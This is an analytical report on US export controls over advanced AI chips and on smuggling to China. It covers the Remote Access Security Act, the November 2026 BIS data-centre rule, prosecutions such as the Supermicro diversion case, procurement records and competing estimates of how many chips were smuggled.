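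Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that he told Congress cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the export controls. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would extend BIS's authority to cases where foreign persons use the internet or a cloud service to access items its regulations already cover. BIS could then require a licence for that access, even if no chip is transferred.

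The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, three months before the hearing. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, a law firm's note on Mondaq, lists two Republicans and two Democrats as the sponsors and cosponsors of the Senate version, S. 3519. By mid-November, the Senate had not passed the bill.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* predicts that providers would need to do more identity checks to comply with the bill. A provider cannot apply for a licence to serve a Chinese company if it does not know that the customer is Chinese.

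### The rule of November 2026

The administration acted before the Senate did. On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule came into force on 19 November, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

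Under the main provision, anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. In BIS's regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape the rule by avoiding obvious questions.

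BIS sets the licence threshold at an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A provider crosses it with 758 H100s or 334 B200s, and the B200s would fill only 42 eight-chip servers. The reported ByteDance project is about 108 times that size. Small Chinese customers can keep renting chips without a licence, but a cluster for training a leading model will almost certainly need one.

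The threshold applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centres", which are sites joined by a network so that they share work and data. This makes it harder to avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. A company could still rent 300 B200s at each of ten unconnected sites. That would work well for inference, because each site can serve different users, but poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to keep exchanging results.

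The rule also applies when a data centre changes how it uses its chips. Suppose a provider imports 5,000 B200s to serve Japanese customers and later rents them to Alibaba. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a licence for the change. Providers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions".

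The second provision concerns Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Advanced chips going to these countries now need a licence even if no Chinese company will use them. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan says it must do monthly.

BIS also expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate whether their customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by people in the embargoed countries. This is close to the check Alperovitch wanted. It is most relevant to the provider with a hidden Chinese owner, although a well-made front company can still pass.

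### What Chinese companies can still do

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar praised the rule as closing a loophole and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The rule is less strict than that, because BIS will review applications case by case and can approve a large cluster for ByteDance. How BIS will use this discretion will become clear only when it starts deciding applications.

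"Commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products a user sees, are exempt. BIS does not consider them an equal threat to national security. They are also a large part of ByteDance's business, and the same B200s that run a video feed can later train a language model. A provider would have to notice the change, but providers do not normally monitor what their customers compute.

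Under the rule, BIS regulates the shipment or transfer of the chip, based on what the data centre will do with it. Some news reports overstate the rule, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which describes it as treating remote access as an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without fully reversing it.

A rule about exports and transfers abroad does not appear to cover chips in US data centres, because those chips have not left the country. Feith mentioned Ashburn, Virginia, as one of the places where Chinese companies can rent advanced chips. The committee had asked for restrictions on American providers as well, and the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a clearer basis for them. The committee also wanted to limit remote use of advanced Western AI models, which the new provisions on chips and data centres do not address.

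The legal position of older projects is also unclear. BIS wrote in November that exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips "for" entities with headquarters in China. This could mean only chips that such an entity buys, or it could also include chips that an independent provider buys to serve one. The broader reading would put the legality of the ByteDance project in doubt from the start, but it is hard to reconcile with BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, or with the committee's reading of the law in April.

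### Objections from the industry and from host countries

Before the rule, American objections were mainly about cost and innovation. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, written about an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill, said the two would probably hinder foreign adversaries but would also limit AI development in the United States. The law-firm note on Mondaq predicted that cloud companies would need to check customers more closely and keep records of individual transactions. The November rule spares American companies part of this burden. A Malaysian provider now needs a licence to bring B200s into Johor, while an American competitor there can import the same chips without one and report them.

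Providers with Chinese customers have more to lose. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is about five times the value of the ByteDance project. Because the figure includes delays, some of the business may return if BIS grants licences.

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators on 18 November that they should comply with the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that Johari was also asking Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they apply to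 services for third parties, which is crucial for a provider whose customer may rent the machines out again.

Malaysia also has reason to avoid an open dispute. BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. After BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List in late November, Malaysia's investment authority prepared to advise data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them services.

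*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could have trouble raising money. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project predicted that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The manager's reason for this guess was that some operators had arranged for large amounts of electricity in advance and reserved half of that capacity for Chinese clients.

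On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese AI companies may switch to training models in China and using data centres abroad for inference, the reverse of the pattern the committee described in April. Inference can use smaller, separate groups of chips that stay below the threshold. Training in China would require more powerful chips there, but Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China and Chinese chips are still weaker. Training there would therefore make smuggled chips more attractive to some companies.

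## How smuggling networks move servers to China

Nvidia is not allowed to sell Blackwell chips to anyone in China, so a Chinese company that wants them in its own building has to rely on smugglers. At the prices sellers in mainland China were asking in October 2026, a broker who got one eight-chip Blackwell server across the border could in principle make a profit of more than $2 million.

### The common pattern

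American prosecutors have repeatedly described much the same method, which EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) traces through five federal cases. The smugglers first need a customer that the server maker will accept. Manufacturers ask who will use the machines and where, so a front company places the order and signs as the end user. The front company may exist only on paper, or it may do enough real business to look convincing.

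The servers then go to a third country, usually Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore. Before November 2026 this shipment generally needed no licence if the buyer was not Chinese, so it looked like any legal export. The smugglers broke the law by lying about the destination and by sending the servers on to China.

Before the last leg of the trip, workers repack the servers in plain boxes or give them another brand's labels, and the customs papers list some other product. The money usually starts in China or Hong Kong, which can expose a scheme because the company that claims to be the customer is not the one paying.

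All of this comes from schemes that investigators discovered. Networks that have escaped notice may work differently, or may simply be more careful.

### The charges against Supermicro's co-founder

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales from its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

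The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers from Supermicro as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, then shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and on to the buyer. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers contained B200, H100 and H200 chips, and nobody involved had a licence.

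The first obstacle was Supermicro's own compliance staff, who check that sales follow the export rules. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment, reports that they put holds on shipments and began audits as the buyer's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for all the servers it was ordering.

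Prosecutors say that when Supermicro's auditors visited a warehouse in August 2025, the defendants had set out thousands of non-working copies of the company's servers, while the real ones were already in China. The defendants allegedly reused some of these dummies for a US Commerce Department inspection in December.

Before that second visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the dummies and used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they moved onto the dummies and their boxes. They then repacked everything in Supermicro's packaging. Surveillance cameras filmed them. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story, the indictment also accuses Sun of lying to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection.

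If the allegations are true, the scheme got past the usual checks by both the seller and the government. Compliance staff had noticed that the orders looked wrong, but a board member was allegedly working against them.

### What the $2.5 billion measures

Moolenaar opened the April hearing with this case and valued it at $2.5 billion. The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that the three defendants faced charges "for diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia-powered servers to China". But according to the Justice Department's summary of the indictment, $2.5 billion is what the Southeast Asian intermediary paid Supermicro for servers in 2024 and 2025.

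Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they put a value on the diversion. The AI Diffusion Rule may explain the rush, since it would have made it harder to send large numbers of chips to Southeast Asia from 15 May.

The total that reached China was probably well above $510 million, since the alleged scheme ran for much longer than three weeks. The number of dummies also suggests a higher total. Prosecutors say there were "thousands", and in late 2025 an eight-chip H200 server sold in China for about 2 million yuan, or roughly $280,000. If the dummies stood in for 2,000 missing servers, those servers would have been worth about $560 million at that price. However, prosecutors have not alleged that each dummy replaced one diverted server.

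Officials' descriptions of the scale vary. In the Justice Department's press release, FBI official James Barnacle accuses the defendants of diverting "hundreds of servers". In the version from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, he accuses them of "conspiring to divert significant quantities". A safe reading is that prosecutors allege at least half a billion dollars of diversion, and that this one buyer could have passed on at most $2.5 billion from the purchases they describe.

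### The defendants and the company

Sun initially pleaded not guilty, but on 8 October 2026 pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The original indictment had charged each defendant with only the first three. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027.

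Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars* reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty and was released on a $5 million bond. The court moved the trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, a demand for documents in a criminal investigation. The lawyer argued that those documents might help the defence. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

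Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, had not appeared in court by October 2026, and no jury has heard the case. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang did.

Supermicro is not a defendant, as its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) noted on the day the charges became public. The company cut ties with all three defendants, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, told investors that Supermicro was a victim. His claim is consistent with the indictment, which alleges that the defendants deceived the company's compliance team, but the alleged scheme also brought Supermicro about $2.5 billion in sales.

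Supermicro (2026) announced in August that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" had known of the alleged scheme. This finding does not cover Liaw, who had already left. The investigation also found that Supermicro had not "directly" sold controlled products to "known restricted parties or locations". This does not contradict prosecutors, who do not allege direct sales to China. The company nevertheless disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct, and dismissed some of them.

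*Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) describes an earlier internal review that should make outsiders cautious. In 2024 a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at Supermicro had tried to evade export controls, but court records date the alleged smuggling to the same period. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has also demanded documents about the company's customers.

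Taiwan has brought its own case, questioning four Supermicro employees in July 2026 and indicting nine people in August over exports to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that the nine include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, and that prosecutors accuse them of forging documents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, the servers held B300s, which are newer than any chip American prosecutors named in March, so the two cases may concern at least partly different shipments.

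### The unnamed buyer

American prosecutors have not named the Southeast Asian company. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company with an important role in Thailand's national AI programme, and reported that Alibaba was one of several final customers. Both claims came from unnamed sources, and Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify them.

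Alibaba denied the report, telling Reuters that it had no business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and that it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Quartz (2026) noted in May that American authorities had not publicly accused either Alibaba or OBON of wrongdoing. Supermicro would have had more difficulty screening a buyer like OBON than a shell company, because a national AI programme is a believable reason to order many servers.

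### Six other cases

The other cases are smaller. The table shows the stage five of them had reached when the committee published its findings in April 2026, and some may have progressed since.

| Case | Front company or stated buyer | Route | Scale | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Luxuriate Your Life | Singapore | Nine arrests, raids on 22 sites | Three people charged, February 2025 |
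| Los Angeles | ALX Solutions | Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars, at least 21 shipments | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Florida | Janford Realtor | Malaysia and Thailand | $3.89 million in transfers from China | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Texas (Operation Gatekeeper) | Not named by the committee | Not given by the committee | At least $160 million exported or attempted | One guilty plea, two others charged, December 2025 |
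| Georgia | Two Thai companies | Thailand | $170 million order, not completed | Three people charged, March 2026 |

Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas case, has the strongest evidence because one defendant admitted smuggling and unlawful exports. A businessman and his company received more than $50 million by wire from China. Warehouse workers took instructions from a Chinese-language group chat, labeled H100s and H200s with an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and declared them for export as "adapters". The figure of at least $160 million includes chips that the smugglers only tried to export, so it does not show how many reached China.

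The allegations against the other Gatekeeper defendants, including Benlin Yuan, remain unproven. In the complaint against Yuan, which the Justice Department (2025) filed on 28 November, a Commerce Department agent dates the alleged conspiracy back to November 2023, weeks after BIS tightened its limits on AI chips. The alleged Supermicro scheme began at about the same time.

In the Florida case, the front company, Janford Realtor, presented itself as an estate agency in Tampa, a business unrelated to exporting AI technology. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against two Americans and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. The scheme received $3.89 million in funding from China, a figure that cannot be compared directly with figures for the value of servers.

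Prosecutors in the ALX case rely partly on the fact that the money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, although the stated customers were in Singapore and Malaysia. The two defendants are Chinese nationals who allegedly used ALX as a front.

In Singapore's fraud case, prosecutors accuse the defendants of misleading the companies that supplied Dell and Supermicro servers by falsely presenting Luxuriate Your Life as the end user. Singapore can prosecute a lie to a supplier whether or not American export rules applied to the goods. Fraud charges therefore give countries along the smuggling route a way to act without enforcing another country's export controls.

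The sixth case dates from autumn 2026. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California technology company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers with Nvidia components. The allegation was only about a week old when Sun pleaded guilty.

### Why the Thai orders failed

In the Georgia case, the sellers' checks appear to have worked. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring*, neither of the two orders it describes went through. The committee still listed the case among those that showed the growing scale of smuggling.

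The defendants are Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware firm for a Thai company, for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 paid more than $20 million in advance.

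While the hardware firm was preparing a compliance review, English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the correspondence. An employee noticed that Zheng's company was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai customer was on the email. The chipmaker then tried to confirm who would use the chips in Thailand but could not, and the sale did not go ahead.

In April 2024, English allegedly ordered another 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, but that order failed too. Prosecutors have since obtained the group's messages. In an exchange about the company details a seller would want, English wrote, "I'm not breaking my back. I fake these weeks ago." When Kelly drafted a message to recruit partners, Zheng replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA."

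These are still only accusations. If both sets are accurate, the people behind the Thai orders were outsiders with an unconvincing story, and a few basic questions were enough to stop them. At Supermicro, a senior executive was helping the customer answer such questions, and better paperwork would have done little to prevent that. Because some attempted orders are stopped, their size is a poor guide to how many servers reached China.

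### What Chinese procurement records show about buyers

Court cases usually provide much more information about the sellers than about the final customers. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks through public records, searched Chinese government documents for buyers. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million (C4ADS, 2026).

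That is about $30,000 a chip, and 56 chips would fill only seven large servers. C4ADS argues its findings "almost certainly understate" the true number, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, over about six months. The chips were often part of much larger contracts, which makes them easy to miss. Private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance do not normally publish their purchases in this way.

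C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* gives examples from four Chinese institutions. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to control container terminal equipment remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. Minzu University bought a facial-recognition server for classrooms, and Peking University's Health Science Centre bought restricted networking equipment for medical AI.

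Some of the chips in these contracts may have entered China lawfully years earlier, since Nvidia could legally sell A100s there until October 2022 and A800s until October 2023. Reselling such a chip within China might still need an American licence, but would not require smuggling. The contracts are better evidence that Chinese institutions can still buy restricted chips from local dealers than of how those dealers got them. C4ADS stresses that most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, but those ties do not show what the institutions used the chips for, and the stated purposes in its examples are civilian.

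C4ADS's trade records list 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth a total of about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of a single server. Smugglers therefore seem to use small shipments as well as the huge orders in the Supermicro case. Routes through India or Vietnam also avoid the countries that American prosecutors mention most.

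### Megaspeed

C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose subsidiary reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor. Press reports describe Megaspeed as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with purchases of $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. That is nearly twice what the intermediary in the Supermicro case bought.

The $4.6 billion is a total for imports, and chips that Megaspeed imported may still be in Malaysian data centres. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had looked into Megaspeed and found no reason to believe that anyone was diverting its products. BIS has since put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which it can do without proving a crime in court.

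Whether Megaspeed violated export controls depends on who owns it as well as where its chips are. C4ADS found a complicated set of owners who "may have ties" to China, which leaves the question of ownership open. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is in China, its purchases probably needed licences even if every chip stayed in Malaysia, so it could have been involved in export violations without smuggling anything into China.

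### DeepSeek's Blackwell chips

The most important claim about a buyer is that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on "several thousand" Blackwell chips, which The Information reported in December 2025. The committee wrote that a senior Trump administration official confirmed this to Reuters in February 2026. The official said the chips were "likely clustered" in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the company would probably remove technical signs that could reveal which chips it had used.

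The location matters because Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia, so using them does not by itself show that anyone broke the law. Inner Mongolia is in China, where Nvidia had no permission to sell them. If the official was right, somebody must have diverted the chips.

The public evidence is thin. The official was anonymous, and the word "likely" suggests that the government was inferring the location. The committee also cited an April 2026 Bloomberg report that DeepSeek was hiring engineers for the Inner Mongolia facility, but any data centre needs engineers, whatever chips it uses. The committee included no reply from DeepSeek, and none of the criminal cases it listed names DeepSeek as a customer.

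The Information's original report described data centres built abroad to pass inspection, which smugglers then took apart and shipped to China. Nvidia replied in December 2025 that it had seen no proof of this and that such smuggling seemed "farfetched", though it would follow up any tip. Three months later, prosecutors accused the Supermicro defendants of filling warehouses with thousands of dummy servers. The accusation makes an elaborate deception of inspectors harder to dismiss, though it does not confirm the report about DeepSeek.

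### How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

Chinese companies can also use a front company to have chips made. Huawei designs its own AI processors, but Chinese factories cannot yet make advanced ones in large numbers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, could easily produce them, but US rules have stopped it from making them for Huawei since 2020. The rules apply to TSMC because its factories depend on American technology.

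In October 2024, researchers took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found that TSMC had made the chiplet that did its main calculations. A chiplet is one of several pieces of silicon packaged together to form a processor. TSMC had made nearly three million of these chiplets for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to the committee, Sophgo ordered them as its own product and then passed them to Huawei. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

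Huawei's later processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two of these chiplets, so three million would be enough for up to about 1.5 million processors. The committee cites an American estimate that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. At that rate, one false customer may have supplied the main component for more than seven years of production. Huawei would also need enough high-bandwidth memory to finish the processors, and China makes very little of it.

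As in server smuggling, the supplier believed, or at least accepted, a false account of who would use the product. But this deception did not involve shipping through a third country or moving serial numbers. TSMC could also have compared the design with what it knew of Huawei's processors, whereas a seller of finished servers learns nothing about the real customer from the server itself. The committee reported that TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion and had stopped working with other customers over similar concerns. Disputes continued over how to classify other Chinese AI chips, including the S60, designed by Enflame.

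### The foundry due-diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Foundries are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Before the rule, they could largely rely on what customers told them about a chip's performance. Now they must presume that any chip made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or finer is a controlled AI processor, unless there is a specific reason to treat it otherwise.

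One such reason is that BIS has approved the designer. Another is that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the tiny switches that carry out its computations. Alternative limits allow somewhat more transistors in chips without high-bandwidth memory. The transistor count is useful because a foundry or packaging company can estimate it from the physical chip, whereas performance figures come from the customer.

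The committee called these exceptions "a fundamental flaw", arguing that a Chinese designer without BIS approval can keep a chip just below the transistor limit and still get more performance than the export controls allow. A rough calculation supports this. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. A chip with 30 billion transistors and the same performance per transistor would have a TPP of about 5,900, well above the limit of 4,800. Few Chinese designers could match Nvidia's efficiency, but they would need only about four-fifths of it to reach the limit.

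The committee asked Congress to have BIS remove the exceptions and vet designers faster. Phone processors can have around 20 billion transistors, so without the exceptions a foundry would have to presume that an ordinary phone chip from an unapproved designer was a controlled AI processor. The change would delay many products unrelated to training AI models unless BIS could approve legitimate designers quickly. Even without the exceptions, a designer with BIS's approval could still order chips for somebody else, a weakness that the Sophgo case exposed.

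## How many chips each route has supplied

At the April hearing, Moolenaar said China had illegally obtained anywhere from "tens of thousands of chips to several hundred thousand chips". He named no source. In a report released the same morning, the House Select Committee on China listed smuggling cases but did not estimate a total.

His range closely matches one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. If this was his source, Moolenaar presented a one-year estimate as a total. The other main estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers 2024 and 2025 and is considerably higher, but it came out 13 days after the hearing.

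### The CNAS estimate for 2024

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Grunewald and Fist estimated the number with a Monte Carlo simulation. They set a plausible range for each unknown quantity, then had a computer repeatedly pick random values from those ranges and calculate a total. The median total was about 140,000 chips.

Grunewald and Fist's model has two pathways. In the first, many small sellers get chips through shell companies abroad, and the total is the number of sellers multiplied by the number of chips each one sells. By July 2024 the Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips and had confirmed 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month.

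Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,570 chips a year per seller, gives roughly 118,000 chips a year. The two lowest values give fewer than 8,000, and the two highest give 1.8 million. Most of this spread comes from sales per seller, where the top of the range is 59 times the bottom, compared with four times for the number of sellers.

There is little evidence on how many chips each seller sells. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of about 200 a year, and at that rate 75 sellers would sell only 15,000. Grunewald and Fist assumed more because journalists had also found single orders for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Their median therefore depends heavily on how many sellers handle orders that large. Journalists are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones, which would push the estimate up, but the biggest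 sellers may also be the best at avoiding attention, which would push it down.

In the second pathway, cloud providers in South and Southeast Asia order chips in bulk and divert some of them to China. The model assumes one to ten such providers, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The maximum is therefore nearly a million diverted chips a year. Grunewald and Fist estimated a 20% chance that both pathways were operating, a 75% chance that only the first was, and a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong.

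The largest cases to emerge since then look more like the second pathway. In both the Supermicro indictment and the reports about Megaspeed, a single company bought billions of dollars' worth of servers. Grunewald and Fist may therefore have given bulk buyers too little weight, although much of that buying was in 2025. However, they warned that they had focused on ways smuggling could succeed and had probably underestimated its difficulties.

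They also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If every listing had the average stock for its type, the total would be about 98,000 chips. Some listings were probably fake, and two dealers can advertise the same goods.

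Confirmed transactions support a much smaller number. The technology analyst Gregory Allen told Congress in written testimony that journalists at The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks in 2024, each with evidence of more than $100 million in completed H100 deals. One reported order was for 2,400 H100s at $120 million, or $50,000 each. Eight networks at $100 million each comes to $800 million, which would buy 16,000 chips at that price. The public evidence for 2024 fits the bottom of Moolenaar's range, and the higher figures are extrapolations.

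### H100-equivalents

Counting chips gives an old A100 the same weight as a new B200, so researchers often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the usual method, which is to divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's.

In H100-equivalents, an H200 counts as 1 and an H20 as 0.15. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2.5 for a B200, since it converts roughly 80,000 chips from the Supermicro case, half of them B200s, into 141,000 H100-equivalents. Using the B200's total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000 gives 2.3. The two results probably differ because Nvidia rates the chip differently in different servers.

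Like TPP, the unit does not account for memory, an omission that matters most for the H20. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, puts the H20 at 20% faster than the H100 for inference. On that basis, an H20 would count as 1.2 units, eight times its official value.

### Epoch AI's two estimates

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, made two separate estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China and then combined them. One estimate looks at chips leaving the legal supply chain, and the other at chips reaching buyers in China.

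For the first, it listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 90% of that. The Megaspeed figure is inferred from press reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for.

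Epoch AI then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. For Supermicro, it assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers went to China, since the indictment alleges that the smugglers diverted "most of the servers". Finally, it scaled the result up to account for undiscovered smuggling, using a middle estimate that 25% had been discovered and a range of 10% to 80%. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

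Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the discovery rate. If the total is 530,000 and a quarter of it has been discovered, the estimate in effect includes about 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 chips. With that number held fixed, discovery rates of 10% and 80% give totals of 1.3 million and about 165,000, which span almost the whole published range.

Epoch AI based its 25% detection rate partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argued that smuggling is easier to discover than to stop, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. A 25% rate implies that about 400,000 H100-equivalents remain undiscovered, nearly three times the Supermicro total, which may be too many if huge schemes are harder to hide than small ones. Investigators may also already know of other large schemes that are not yet public. BIS put a hold on Supermicro's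 shipments to its Southeast Asian buyer long before the indictment became public.

The second estimate is based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers can advertise openly. For 2024, Epoch AI reused the CNAS assumptions about the number of sellers and their sales. For 2025, it widened the assumed range to between 20 and 200 sellers. It also allowed for much larger sellers from April to July 2025, when Washington was blocking the H20, because the Financial Times had found one dealer with nearly $400 million of sales. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

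This method can count a chip twice if one dealer sells it to another. It can also miss dealers who never advertise.

Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion, and arrived at a median of 660,000 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range because a high result from one model is often offset by a low result from the other, which is reasonable only if the models' errors are unrelated. But five of the smuggling cases appear in both sets of evidence, and both draw on the same few newspapers, so the range should probably be wider than the published one.

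### Comparing the estimates

Epoch AI also compared its results with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Zakaria | Starts from the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
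| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

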